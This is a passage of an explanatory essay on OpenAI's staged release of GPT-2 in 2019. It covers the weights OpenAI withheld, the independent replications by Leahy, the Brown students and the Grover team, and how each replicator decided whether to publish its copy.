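# Independent replication of large language models and the value of withholding model weights

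## GPT-2 and the question of withheld weights

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full model because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version instead. Other groups began rebuilding the full model from the public description, and by August several had told OpenAI that they had succeeded. OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019.

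The GPT-2 episode is an early case in a continuing dispute over whether a developer achieves anything by withholding a language model when others can build an equivalent. The answer depends on who has to wait, for how long, and what anyone does in the meantime.

### Weights and access to them

OpenAI mainly withheld GPT-2's weights, which are a file of numbers. GPT-2 and its successors are neural networks, programs that pass their input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and the full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values.

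GPT-2's training had one objective, to predict the next word from all the words before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, treat a text $x$ as a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ (words or fragments of words) and split its probability into a chain of predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

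At each position the network gives a probability to every one of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The training program looks at how much probability went to the token that really came next, works out for each weight which small change would have raised it, and makes that change. GPT-2 took these corrections in batches of 512 passages of up to 1,024 tokens, so roughly half a million predictions went into each adjustment. Progress shows as falling perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts:

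$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are about as uncertain as a guess among ten equally likely words. Developers now follow pretraining with further stages, together called post-training, that fit the model to particular uses, but GPT-2 was only pretrained.

Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. But anyone who has the system's weights can copy them cheaply, like any other large file. They can also run the model on their own machines, train it further on material of their choosing (fine-tuning), remove its safeguards and pass it on. Publication is irreversible, because a hosting site can delete its own copy of a model but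 not the copies people have already downloaded.

A developer can also let people use a model on its servers without giving them the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without having a copy. He compares hosted access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer can vet users, monitor their requests, block those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, but only if users don't have the weights themselves.

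According to Shevlane, publishing most of the information and holding back a little is a poor substitute. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get no text from the model unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it.

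"Withholding" a model can mean withholding only its weights or withholding all access to it. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3, the next model in the series, but let approved customers use it through its servers. With the larger versions of GPT-2, the public at first got neither weights nor hosted access. In the spring of 2019, anyone who wanted the full model and wasn't one of OpenAI's chosen research partners had to build it themselves or wait for OpenAI to release it.

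### What a copy requires

Rebuilding a language model takes an architecture (the layout of the network), training data, code and settings, computing power, and the know-how to make them work together. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it disclosed a lot about some of these and little about others.

| Ingredient | Published in February 2019 | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Number and width of layers, vocabulary size, passage length, changes from the earlier GPT | Little of substance |
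| Data | The method for building the dataset, WebText | WebText itself |
| Code and settings | Code for generating text; batch size | Training code; the learning rates |
| Compute | No figure in the announcement | Nothing that money could not rent |
| Know-how | Whatever a reader can learn from the paper | The experience of the people who did it |

Radford and colleagues described in detail how they collected the training data, which looks like the biggest gap for anyone trying to replicate the model. They took every outbound link on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the site's approval points. They used two named programs to extract the text from 45 million links, left out links created after December 2017, and removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages. That left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. A competent programmer could follow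 those steps to build a similar, if not identical, dataset.

The missing training settings are a smaller omission, but they could cause more trouble. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. Radford and colleagues report tuning it by hand for each model size but don't give the values, so anyone repeating the work had to search for them again.

According to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, the original GPT-2 training run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for seven days, which cost about $43,000 at the time (quoted in Willison (2026)). That figure covers a single training run and excludes any failed runs a newcomer would also have to pay for.

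Money also does not provide all the know-how needed to replicate a model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in 2019. He conceded that it matched the original in most technical details but performed significantly worse (Leahy (2019), in *Addendum*).

### The staged release

OpenAI meant its February 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2's weights to be temporary. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time in between to study the effects. The last and largest version came out on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the same day. This was 264 days after the February announcement.

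| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Figure in the original paper | Layers | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | 12 | 35.13 |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 24 | 15.60 |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 36 | 10.87 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1,542 million | 48 | 8.63 |

The two sets of parameter counts describe the same models. Older articles refer to 117M and 345M models because OpenAI, as it later explained, had miscounted. The last column, from Radford and colleagues, gives perplexity on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must guess the final word of a passage using a long stretch of context. By that measure, the largest model available to the public in May achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from the smallest model to the full one, and the largest available in August achieved over nine-tenths. Perplexity does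 not measure danger, though, and OpenAI judged in May that the 355M model still produced coherent text much less easily than the full model.

OpenAI gave its reasons for withholding the weights in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published in February and updated in May. It named four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results. It argued that its strategy would initially limit the number of organisations able to do so and give the field "more time to have a discussion", but did not argue that withholding would prevent the misuses. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

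OpenAI also considered replication in its later release decisions. Before publishing the 355M model, it weighed, among other factors, how likely others were to build and publish something similar, and how soon. It thought many actors could already easily build a system of that size. Meanwhile, it shared the larger models privately. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, describes agreements with four universities and institutes, some of which received the model itself and some a secure interface to it.

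By November the case for waiting had weakened. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release of weights, and noted that others had published larger models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the community an example of a complete staged release. The last weeks of the delay therefore served partly as a demonstration, so the 264-day figure overstates how long OpenAI believed it was withholding something dangerous.

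In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark revisits the decision. Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later moved to the AI company Anthropic, draws a comparison with financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

### The argument against withholding

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that the decision was unusual in a field that normally shares its trained models. He described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, with some calling the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights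 group, made the more substantial complaint that powerful actors could recreate the risks anyway, while independent researchers could not study them without the model. The case against withholding has three steps, each of which relies on an unstated assumption.

1. Other people can rebuild the model from public information. This assumes that the published description is sufficient, that the compute is affordable, and that the copy performs as well as the original on the task that matters.
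2. So the people who would misuse the model can have it anyway. This assumes that they are among those able to rebuild it, or that somebody who does rebuild it will pass it to them.
3. So withholding delays nothing that matters. This assumes that the remaining delay is too short to be useful, or that nobody would use it, and that the developer gains nothing else by keeping control.

The argument from replication depends mostly on the assumption that if others can rebuild a model, so can the people who would misuse it, which is easy to assume without noticing. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that researchers at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the full model. It concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and compute could have done the same. That is true, but it leaves open how many bad actors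 have the skill and compute.

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three tiers: people with little skill and few resources, people with moderate programming ability who might build a spam tool, and well-funded professional groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers. The argument's assumption that misusers can replicate a model holds for an intelligence service that can hire machine-learning engineers, but not for a lone harasser who has never trained a model, even one who can run a downloaded program.

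In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "counterfactual possession" for the underlying question of whether an actor would have obtained the same knowledge without publication. They warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, since these are the hardest to impede and there are many others. They think publication makes the most difference to actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not expert enough to discover it themselves. The same reasoning applies to defenders. Companies that must guard against misuse gain little from a model's release if they could easily build the model themselves.

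Being able to replicate a model, replicating it, and publishing the copy are also separate steps. In its August 2019 update, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that no one had yet publicly released a full-size model. OpenAI did not name the groups or report how closely their models matched its own, so the figure is imprecise. Still, the ability to replicate GPT-2 was fairly widespread by then, and several organisations had used it. The lone harasser was no better off than in February, because no one had published a copy.

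Replicators made different decisions about publishing their copies. Leahy announced that he would publish his, then changed his mind. The Brown group published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, working with the University of Washington, had adopted cautious release policies. OpenAI's example may have encouraged some of this restraint. If so, replication did not make withholding pointless, because withholding affected what replicators did with their copies.

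A would-be misuser does not need a faithful replica, either. Any substitute that does the job will serve, and a capability can spread from its first developer by several routes besides replication:

- Independent development: another group builds a comparable or stronger model for its own purposes, as the chipmaker Nvidia did in 2019 with a GPT-2-style model of 8.3 billion parameters.
- Distillation: a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
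- Theft: someone takes the weights from the developer's machines, although the same report found no confirmed public case as of December 2025.
- Another developer's release: a competitor publishes the weights of a similar model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced downloadable models only several months behind the leading private ones.

These routes give the capability to different people. Independent development, like replication, gives it first to organisations with engineers and money. Distillation takes fewer engineers and less money, but it requires the stronger model's outputs, which are available through hosted access. A competitor's release gives the capability to anyone who can download a file, including people whose access the first developer was trying to delay, and the first developer cannot control when that happens.

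## Case reports of how GPT-2 was rebuilt in 2019

The fullest public accounts of attempts to rebuild the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 come from two student projects in the summer of 2019. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy in June that turned out to be worse than the smallest model OpenAI had already released. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a copy that they reported was about as good as the original. Both projects aimed for the same number of parameters and used hardware that Google lent for free, so neither size nor a lack of computing power explains why the first copy was so poor.

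### Leahy's copy

Leahy described his work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a technical post that accompanied the code he published under the username ConnorJL. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time and had never used a Transformer, the type of neural network GPT-2 is, or a TPU, Google's chip for training such networks. He borrowed the chips through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme for researchers. Whenever he ran short, he told the programme's staff, who usually gave him what he asked for without a formal application. He ended up with a preemptible v3-512 pod, a cluster of 512 TPU cores that Google could take back at any time, and trained the full-size model on it for about a week, with interruptions. He believed the pod was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

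The project took Leahy around 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600–800 of his own money for building the dataset and testing code. He spent many of those hours on problems unrelated to language. For example, Google's documentation described a way to chain several small TPUs together, but Leahy's program crashed when he tried it. After hours of looking for his own mistake, he opened the library's source code and found that nobody had written the feature. OpenAI was not withholding this sort of knowledge, which papers never contain.

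Leahy collected his training text in roughly the same way as OpenAI. He started from a list of Reddit links that another programmer had already filtered, downloaded the pages and extracted their text with only one of the two programs OpenAI had used. His links were also newer than OpenAI's. In the notes to his code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he wrote that this step cost about €500.

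Where OpenAI had given no details, he guessed. He was unsure how OpenAI had used dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them) or how the learning rate had changed over the run. GPT-2 trains on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, but web pages vary in length, so he assumed that OpenAI had joined documents end to end with a marker between them. He also added his own rule that, 70% of the time, the program would pick only texts of at least 512 tokens.

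Memory forced another departure. An optimiser is the rule that turns each computed correction into an actual change in the weights. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent corrections and one of their squares. With the weight itself that makes three numbers, and at four bytes each they come to about 18 gigabytes for 1.5 billion weights, before the training program has any room to work in. Leahy could not fit this onto his TPUs even with 16-bit numbers, and had no idea how OpenAI had managed it. He switched to Adafactor, an optimiser that does not store the squares one by one. For a block of weights with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, Adafactor keeps only the row totals $R_i$ and the column totals $C_j$ of the averaged squares, and estimates each individual entry as

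$$\hat V_{ij}=\frac{R_i\,C_j}{\sum_k R_k}$$

For a 1,600 by 1,600 block of weights, a size that occurs throughout the full GPT-2, Adafactor stores 3,200 numbers in place of 2.56 million. The resulting estimate is cruder, and settings that suit Adam may not suit Adafactor.

### How far it fell short

Leahy announced his copy before he had measured it properly. His hardware matched OpenAI's and his code followed the paper as closely as he could, so he took the copy's quality for granted. His *Addendum* lists the problems with his evaluation. He had let training text mix with test text, which inflates the scores because the model has already trained on the answers. He had also used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples he had shown people came from a version of the model about halfway through training. He then got more reliable figures with OpenAI's help.

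The figures are perplexities, where lower is better. The reciprocal of a perplexity is easier to picture: it is the probability that the model gave to the correct word, averaged (geometrically) over the whole test. Leahy reported results on three tests:

- WikiText2 consists of Wikipedia articles, which OpenAI had kept out of GPT-2's training data.
- LAMBADA, the final-word test, uses passages in which, according to Radford and colleagues, a human needs at least 50 tokens of context to get the word right.
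- PTB, the Penn Treebank, is an odd-looking text for a model raised on web pages. NLP-progress, in *Language modeling*, describes the standard version: all words in lower case, most punctuation gone, the letter N in place of numbers and a placeholder for every word outside the 10,000 most frequent.

| Test (perplexity) | OpenAI's 1.5B model | OpenAI's smallest model | Leahy's 1.5B model | Best result before GPT-2 |
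|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 29.41 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 35.13 | 109.47 | 99.8 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 65.85 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The first and third columns come from the *Addendum* and the others from Radford and colleagues, who reported slightly different figures for the full model (18.34 on WikiText2 and 35.76 on PTB). On LAMBADA, the original gave the correct word an average probability of nearly 12%, and Leahy's copy gave it less than 1%. OpenAI estimated human perplexity on the same test at about 1 to 2.

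Leahy's model had more than ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's smallest but scored worse on every test. It also scored worse than the best models from before GPT-2, although those had been trained specifically for the tests. Scoring details cannot explain the gap. Radford and colleagues found that cleaning up the formatting quirks of such datasets improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, and Leahy's model was more than 100 points behind on two of the three. The ratio between the two models' scores is largest on LAMBADA, which may mean that Leahy's was especially bad at using distant context, but that is a guess based on three numbers.

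Leahy thought his model was probably less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. The replication therefore changed nothing for a would-be misuser in June 2019, even though it matched GPT-2 in parameter count. He suggested, however, that someone could train his flawed weights further and get a good 1.5-billion-parameter model with less computing power than training from scratch would take, though he did not test this.

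In June he also believed that he had found the quirks responsible and that they were easy to fix. But in later notes to the code, he wrote that he had not been able to match the original's performance, did not know why, and had found no bug that would explain it. This warning was still in place when Ecosyste.ms indexed the project in 2024. By then he had also released the large model, with the label "inferior", because OpenAI's own was already out.

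The first sign of trouble came before the large run, when he trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 and it was also weaker than OpenAI's. He attributed this to a shorter training run on a single TPU, which was reasonable and may have been correct. But because shorter training could explain the weaker result, he could not use the small model to check whether his code was sound.

### Grover

While Leahy was working in Munich, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence trained a model with the same architecture and had no such trouble. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a generator of news articles built to study machine-written propaganda and ways of detecting it. Grover's three sizes matched the smallest, second-smallest and largest GPT-2 models, and it used OpenAI's vocabulary of tokens.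 But the team trained it on different text, 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 sites, which they extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

The team trained the largest Grover for 800,000 steps on 256 TPU v3 cores over two weeks. At $0.30 per core-hour, this cost about $25,000, and obtaining the data cost another $10,000. Like Leahy, they found that Adam needed too much memory at this size and used Adafactor instead. Unlike OpenAI, they published their settings. They raised the learning rate steadily to 0.0001 over the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it, and they capped the size of every update.

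Leahy's model trained for a week on 512 cores and Grover for two weeks on 256, so each used about 86,000 core-hours. They also had the same number of parameters and the same optimiser. Leahy's model ended up worse than one a tenth of its size, while Grover wrote propaganda that people trusted more than propaganda written by humans. The two are about as close to a matched pair as the 2019 record offers, but this was not a controlled experiment, because the data, code and settings all differed. The default learning rate in Leahy's code was 0.00025, two and a half times Grover's maximum, and its default warm-up was a fifth as long. A learning rate that is too high can ruin a large training run. But the settings file for his largest model may have overridden those defaults, and he never found the cause of the fault.

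Grover was not a strict replication of GPT-2. Zellers and colleagues split each article into fields (site, date, authors, headline, body) and trained the model to generate any field from some of the others, so a user could supply a headline and get a matching article. On news from April 2019, the two smaller Grover models had perplexities more than 5 points lower than those of the GPT-2 models of equal size. The team attributed this to OpenAI's training data also containing much that was not news. Comparing the perplexity of copies is fair only when the test text is equally similar to both models' training data.

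A propagandist, though, would find a better news-writer more useful than a faithful copy of GPT-2, and misleading news articles were the first misuse on OpenAI's list. In the team's own test, paid raters scored articles for trustworthiness on a scale of 1 to 3. Articles from propaganda sites averaged 2.19. When Grover rewrote them from the same headline and details, the average rose to 2.42. Grover was therefore a substitute for the withheld model at one of the tasks OpenAI feared most, about three months after the February announcement. The seven researchers who built it at first shared the largest version only with other researchers. They wrote that training Grover had been challenging but was "easily achievable by real-world adversaries today". They also thanked Google's TPU team for help with the computing infrastructure, which a real-world adversary would presumably not have had.

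### OpenWebText

Gokaslan and Cohen also had to replace WebText, OpenAI's unpublished training data. They rebuilt it from the published description and called the result OpenWebText. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019), a catalogue entry for the dataset, between them give the whole procedure:

1. They took an existing archive of Reddit posts, pulled out every link with more than three upvotes, and removed repeated links and links to videos, PDFs and other files without usable text.
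2. They shuffled the links and divided them among several machines, which downloaded the pages in parallel.
3. They ran Newspaper, one of OpenAI's two extraction programs, to separate the text of each page from its menus and code.
4. They discarded pages that fastText, a quick text classifier from Facebook, did not recognise as English. They also left out Wikipedia, as OpenAI had.
5. They removed near-duplicates, such as the same agency story on two newspaper sites.
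6. They dropped every document shorter than 128 tokens, because short documents tended to be incoherent.

Near-duplicate removal is the only step that calls for a clever method. The students treated a document as the set of all its 5-grams, the overlapping runs of five units that it contains. A standard measure of how similar two such sets $A$ and $B$ are is the share of their combined 5-grams that they have in common:

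$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

They threw out documents whose similarity to another was above 0.5. Checking every pair would be impractical, since 8 million documents make 32 trillion pairs. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, documentation for a later dataset of the same kind, identifies their method as MinHash. A program assigns each distinct 5-gram a random-looking number and records the smallest one in each document. The probability that two documents share the same smallest number equals their similarity, $J(A,B)$. After repeating this with many different sets of numbers, the program sorts documents into buckets by their smallest numbers and compares only those in the same bucket.

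The result was 8,013,769 documents and about 40 gigabytes of text, almost exactly the size of WebText. The match looks reassuring, but the totals hide real differences. OpenAI had mentioned "heuristic based cleaning" without saying what that was, so steps 4 to 6 were partly the students' invention. When OpenAI later released a sample of 260,000 WebText documents, Gokaslan and colleagues saw that some were as short as 40 tokens and none was longer than 1,024. Their own floor was much higher and they had set no ceiling. (1,024 is also the length of GPT-2's passages, so the ceiling may only reflect how OpenAI cut the sample.)

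*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of abusive output from language models, used an automatic scorer to compare abusive language in the two collections. The scorer classed 4.3% of documents in WebText as toxic and 2.1% in OpenWebText, a seemingly faithful reconstruction. Nobody seems to have worked out which filtering choice caused the difference, or whether the difference affected how readily a model would produce abuse, one of the uses OpenAI was worried about.

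OpenWebText has stayed in use longer than the model it was made for. Facebook used it to train its language model RoBERTa, and according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people downloaded it about 1.2 million times from a single hosting site in February 2023. Gokaslan said this was because OpenAI never released its own dataset or training code. Since 2019, anyone trying to rebuild GPT-2 has been able to download OpenWebText instead of repeating the six steps above.

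### The Brown copy

Once they had the data, the students adapted Grover's training program, replacing its news-article objective with GPT-2's plain next-token prediction. They left the settings largely alone because Grover had been trained on a similarly large collection of text. They estimated that training the model took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google's research programme donated, and said that slower or less convenient hardware would have been considerably cheaper.

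| | Grover | Leahy's copy | Brown copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 120 GB of news | Pages linked from Reddit, some newer than OpenAI's | OpenWebText, 40 GB |
| Training code | The team's own | Leahy's own, following the paper | Grover's, with a new objective |
| Hardware | 256 TPU v3 cores for two weeks | 512 TPU v3 cores for about a week | Lent by Google |
| Cost | $25,000 for training, $10,000 for data | €600–800, with free TPUs | About $50,000 at cloud prices, donated |
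| Reported quality | Perplexity of 8.7 on news, given headline and other details | Perplexity of 109.47 on LAMBADA | Perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets |

The last entry in the table deserves some caution because it rests on less evidence than Leahy's failure does. Gokaslan and colleagues evaluated their own model, as Leahy had at first, and "most datasets" implies that the perplexities were not similar on some. They tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers to clarify details of the model and its evaluation, and failed, whereas Leahy had OpenAI's help in scoring his. No outside group is known to have tested the Brown model. Solaiman and colleagues, writing for OpenAI that November, called it "a similar model to GPT-2" but gave no figures. The students did publish the weights, so anyone could check the claim, and it is plausible because they relied on code that had already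 produced a good model.

Later attempts suggest that small shortfalls are common and that experienced people also make mistakes in evaluation. In 2020 the developer bkkaggle, in *Part 1* of a blog series on training language models, reported "almost" replicating the smallest GPT-2, again on TPUs from Google's programme. That copy reached a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText, against 17 for OpenAI's model, after about one eighth as many training steps. If so large a cut in training raised perplexity by only four points, Leahy's interrupted week is unlikely to be the main reason for his result, though a small model may behave differently from a large one. Seven years after the original, Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, reported that his GPT-2-style models followed instructions worse than OpenAI's did. While he was investigating, ChatGPT pointed out a bug in his evaluation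 code. Fixing it changed the ranking of his own models but did not close the gap to OpenAI's.

Methods for finding such faults have since improved. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch with entirely independent software. Throughout the run, the developers compared their model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) with that of a reference run on the same machine. A second reference run on different hardware agreed with the first to within 0.0035. With such a reference, developers can spot a faulty setup early because its loss curve drifts away from the known one. In 2019 the replicators had only OpenAI's final scores, so they learned whether the run had worked only after they had used up the hardware time.

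### What the teams did not have to build

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate without specialised knowledge. Since they had replicated it as two master's students with no experience of language modelling, they concluded that an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could do the same. Their description of the students is fair, but it leaves out a good deal of help they received.

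Replicators got some of their help from OpenAI, whose staged release made the smallest model and the code for running it public in February. This gave them a working example of the architecture, which the paper only described. They could also check their evaluation code by running the smallest model through it and seeing whether they got OpenAI's LAMBADA score of 35.13. Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team all used the tokenizer included in the release, the program that splits text into tokens.

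Both student projects relied on other people's work. Each started from a program that volunteers had written to collect Reddit links. The Grover paper gave settings for training a model of this size properly with Adafactor. It appeared in May, after Leahy had done most of his work and three months before the Brown students published. Two Brown computer science faculty members, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, co-authored the students' report.

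Google provided free or partly free hardware for these projects to people it believed were researchers. The two student copies and bkkaggle's smaller one all ran on TPUs from the same lending programme, and the Grover team had Google Cloud credits and help from the TPU team. Leahy was in fact using some of the same TPUs for a project at the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry. A spammer could have rented equivalent hardware for $25,000 to $50,000 a run, but Leahy's experience suggests that the first run might well have produced nothing useful.

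The Brown result is good evidence that a developer who publishes a detailed paper, a working small model and a tokenizer can expect others to build a competent copy of the large model within about six months, once somebody else has published training code. It is much weaker evidence about a developer who publishes none of these things.

### The groups nobody has described

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, which suggests that the two student projects were not the only replications. It is hard to know how reliable that number is. OpenAI explained in a footnote that such conversations were difficult because they required talking candidly about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach in another organisation. These difficulties would make the count too low. It may well omit the Brown students, who never got an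 answer from the GPT-2 researchers.

The count of "more than five groups" could also be too high, depending on what OpenAI meant by "replicated". In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that students in Munich and at Brown had replicated GPT-2, without distinguishing between the two efforts, although OpenAI had by then helped to establish that the Munich model was far worse than the original. If OpenAI used the word as loosely in its count, some of those groups may have had a model of the right size that wrote poor text. Solaiman and colleagues also mention comparable work by companies, including Salesforce's CTRL, a large language model with more controls over its output, and a text generator from AI21 Labs, which limited its public demonstration to a model the size of those already released. The companies developed these through their own research, so they show that the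 skill was spreading but not how many people could copy GPT-2 if they set out to.

These cases also don't give a success rate. To estimate what replication would have cost a determined outsider, we would need to know how many teams tried and how many gave up. If each attempt costs $c$ and works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected cost of one good model is $c/p$. At $50,000 an attempt, that is $100,000 if half of all attempts succeed and $500,000 if one in ten does. We can't tell from the published cases which rate is closer, because people write up the runs that worked. Leahy's failure is on record only because he announced a success before testing it, and a team that tested first and found a perplexity of 109 would have had little reason to tell anyone.

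## The record of GPT-2's nine months of staged release

Most of the people OpenAI was worried about could not have trained a copy of GPT-2. They needed somebody else to train and publish one, and the Brown students were the first to do so, on 22 August 2019, 189 days after the February announcement. OpenAI released the original 75 days later. Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based partly on interviews with the replicators and OpenAI staff, calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months to download a comparable model.

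### Who published and who waited

At least seven groups outside OpenAI trained a model like GPT-2 in 2019, and each had to decide whether to release the weights.

| Group | Model | Decision about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | 1.5 billion parameters, poor quality | Announced a release in June, then called it off |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute | Grover, the same size as GPT-2 | Gave the largest version to researchers on request from May, published it in September |
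| Hugging Face | Its own GPT-2 model | Promised to publish nothing bigger than OpenAI had |
| AI21 Labs | A GPT-2-style text generator | Published only a 345-million-parameter version |
| Nvidia | 8.3 billion parameters | Published the training code, kept the weights |
| Brown students | 1.5 billion parameters | Published on 22 August |
| Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters | Published in September |

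Leahy, writing as ConnorJL, nearly published first. He promised to release his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In the meantime he released a smaller one, which was slightly larger than OpenAI's 345M version and therefore the largest GPT-2 model the public could download. He told Shevlane that he had taken OpenAI's secrecy for corporate greed, and that putting the model off limits had made copying it more attractive. In an essay of some 11,000 words, he argued that a freely available text generator might push people to deal better with misinformation online, and he asked readers to tell him where he was wrong.

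OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. Jack Clark, who ran its policy team, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 talked to him for about an hour. Clark discussed misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, using the Russian disinformation campaign around the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing.

Leahy changed his mind after a call with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but he worried about later, far more powerful systems, whose developers would need to be able to delay a release without ridicule or pressure from rivals. Leahy did not want to be the famous first case of somebody refusing to cooperate. Six days after his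 essay, he announced that he would not release the model.

By then Leahy also knew that his copy was worse than the smallest GPT-2. One critic replied that withholding it was purely symbolic and protected nobody, since anyone could download a better model, and called the decision a flattering way out of an embarrassing position. Leahy agreed that it was symbolic. But he argued in his *Addendum* that the weights might still have some effect as a starting point for a better model, and that releasing them would undercut his message in any case.

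The critic was right about access, since Leahy's decision did not change what a misuser could get. But the decision does show how a replicator can be persuaded. Leahy had asked for objections while he still believed he had a full-strength copy, and the argument that persuaded him would apply to any model whose developer asked for time, even a harmless one. The argument did not turn him against open models in general. In 2021 he described on The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033* a project he had started with friends to build a model like GPT-3 and release it as open source.

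The Brown students, Gokaslan and colleagues, did publish their model, reasoning that withholding it would achieve little when so many people could make their own. They added that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so an open one would help defenders. Shevlane reports that the students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself but could not get access to it. They did not consult OpenAI's policy team before the release. Google staff, who had lent them the hardware, asked them to release the model quietly because the publicity around Leahy had been unwelcome.

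The students' title, "Because you can too", somewhat overstated how easily others could replicate GPT-2. They told Shevlane that the whole project had used $500,000 of donated computing, most of it on nine further models that turned out no better than the first. They removed that figure from their post because they thought it was misleading, and Gokaslan believed that a patient team could replicate GPT-2 for less than $10,000.

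Most of the groups that waited were not convinced that GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's release policy out of respect for colleagues. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that releasing a large model after borrowing so much from GPT-2 would have been unfair to OpenAI, and that the company expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, considered his team's detector a sufficient defence but did not want to "rub people the wrong way".

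Withholding a model in this way can still leave it fairly easy to get. When researchers emailed Zellers for the largest Grover model, he did little more than search the web for their names before sending it, and his team had already published its training code. In September the team released the largest model to everyone, explaining that several other large models were now public, so adding one would do little harm.

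### Why one publisher is enough

A model becomes available to everyone as soon as one holder publishes it, however many others refuse. Suppose that $n$ groups have a copy and that each publishes with probability $p$, independently of the rest. They all hold back with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of a release is

$$P(\text{release})=1-(1-p)^n$$

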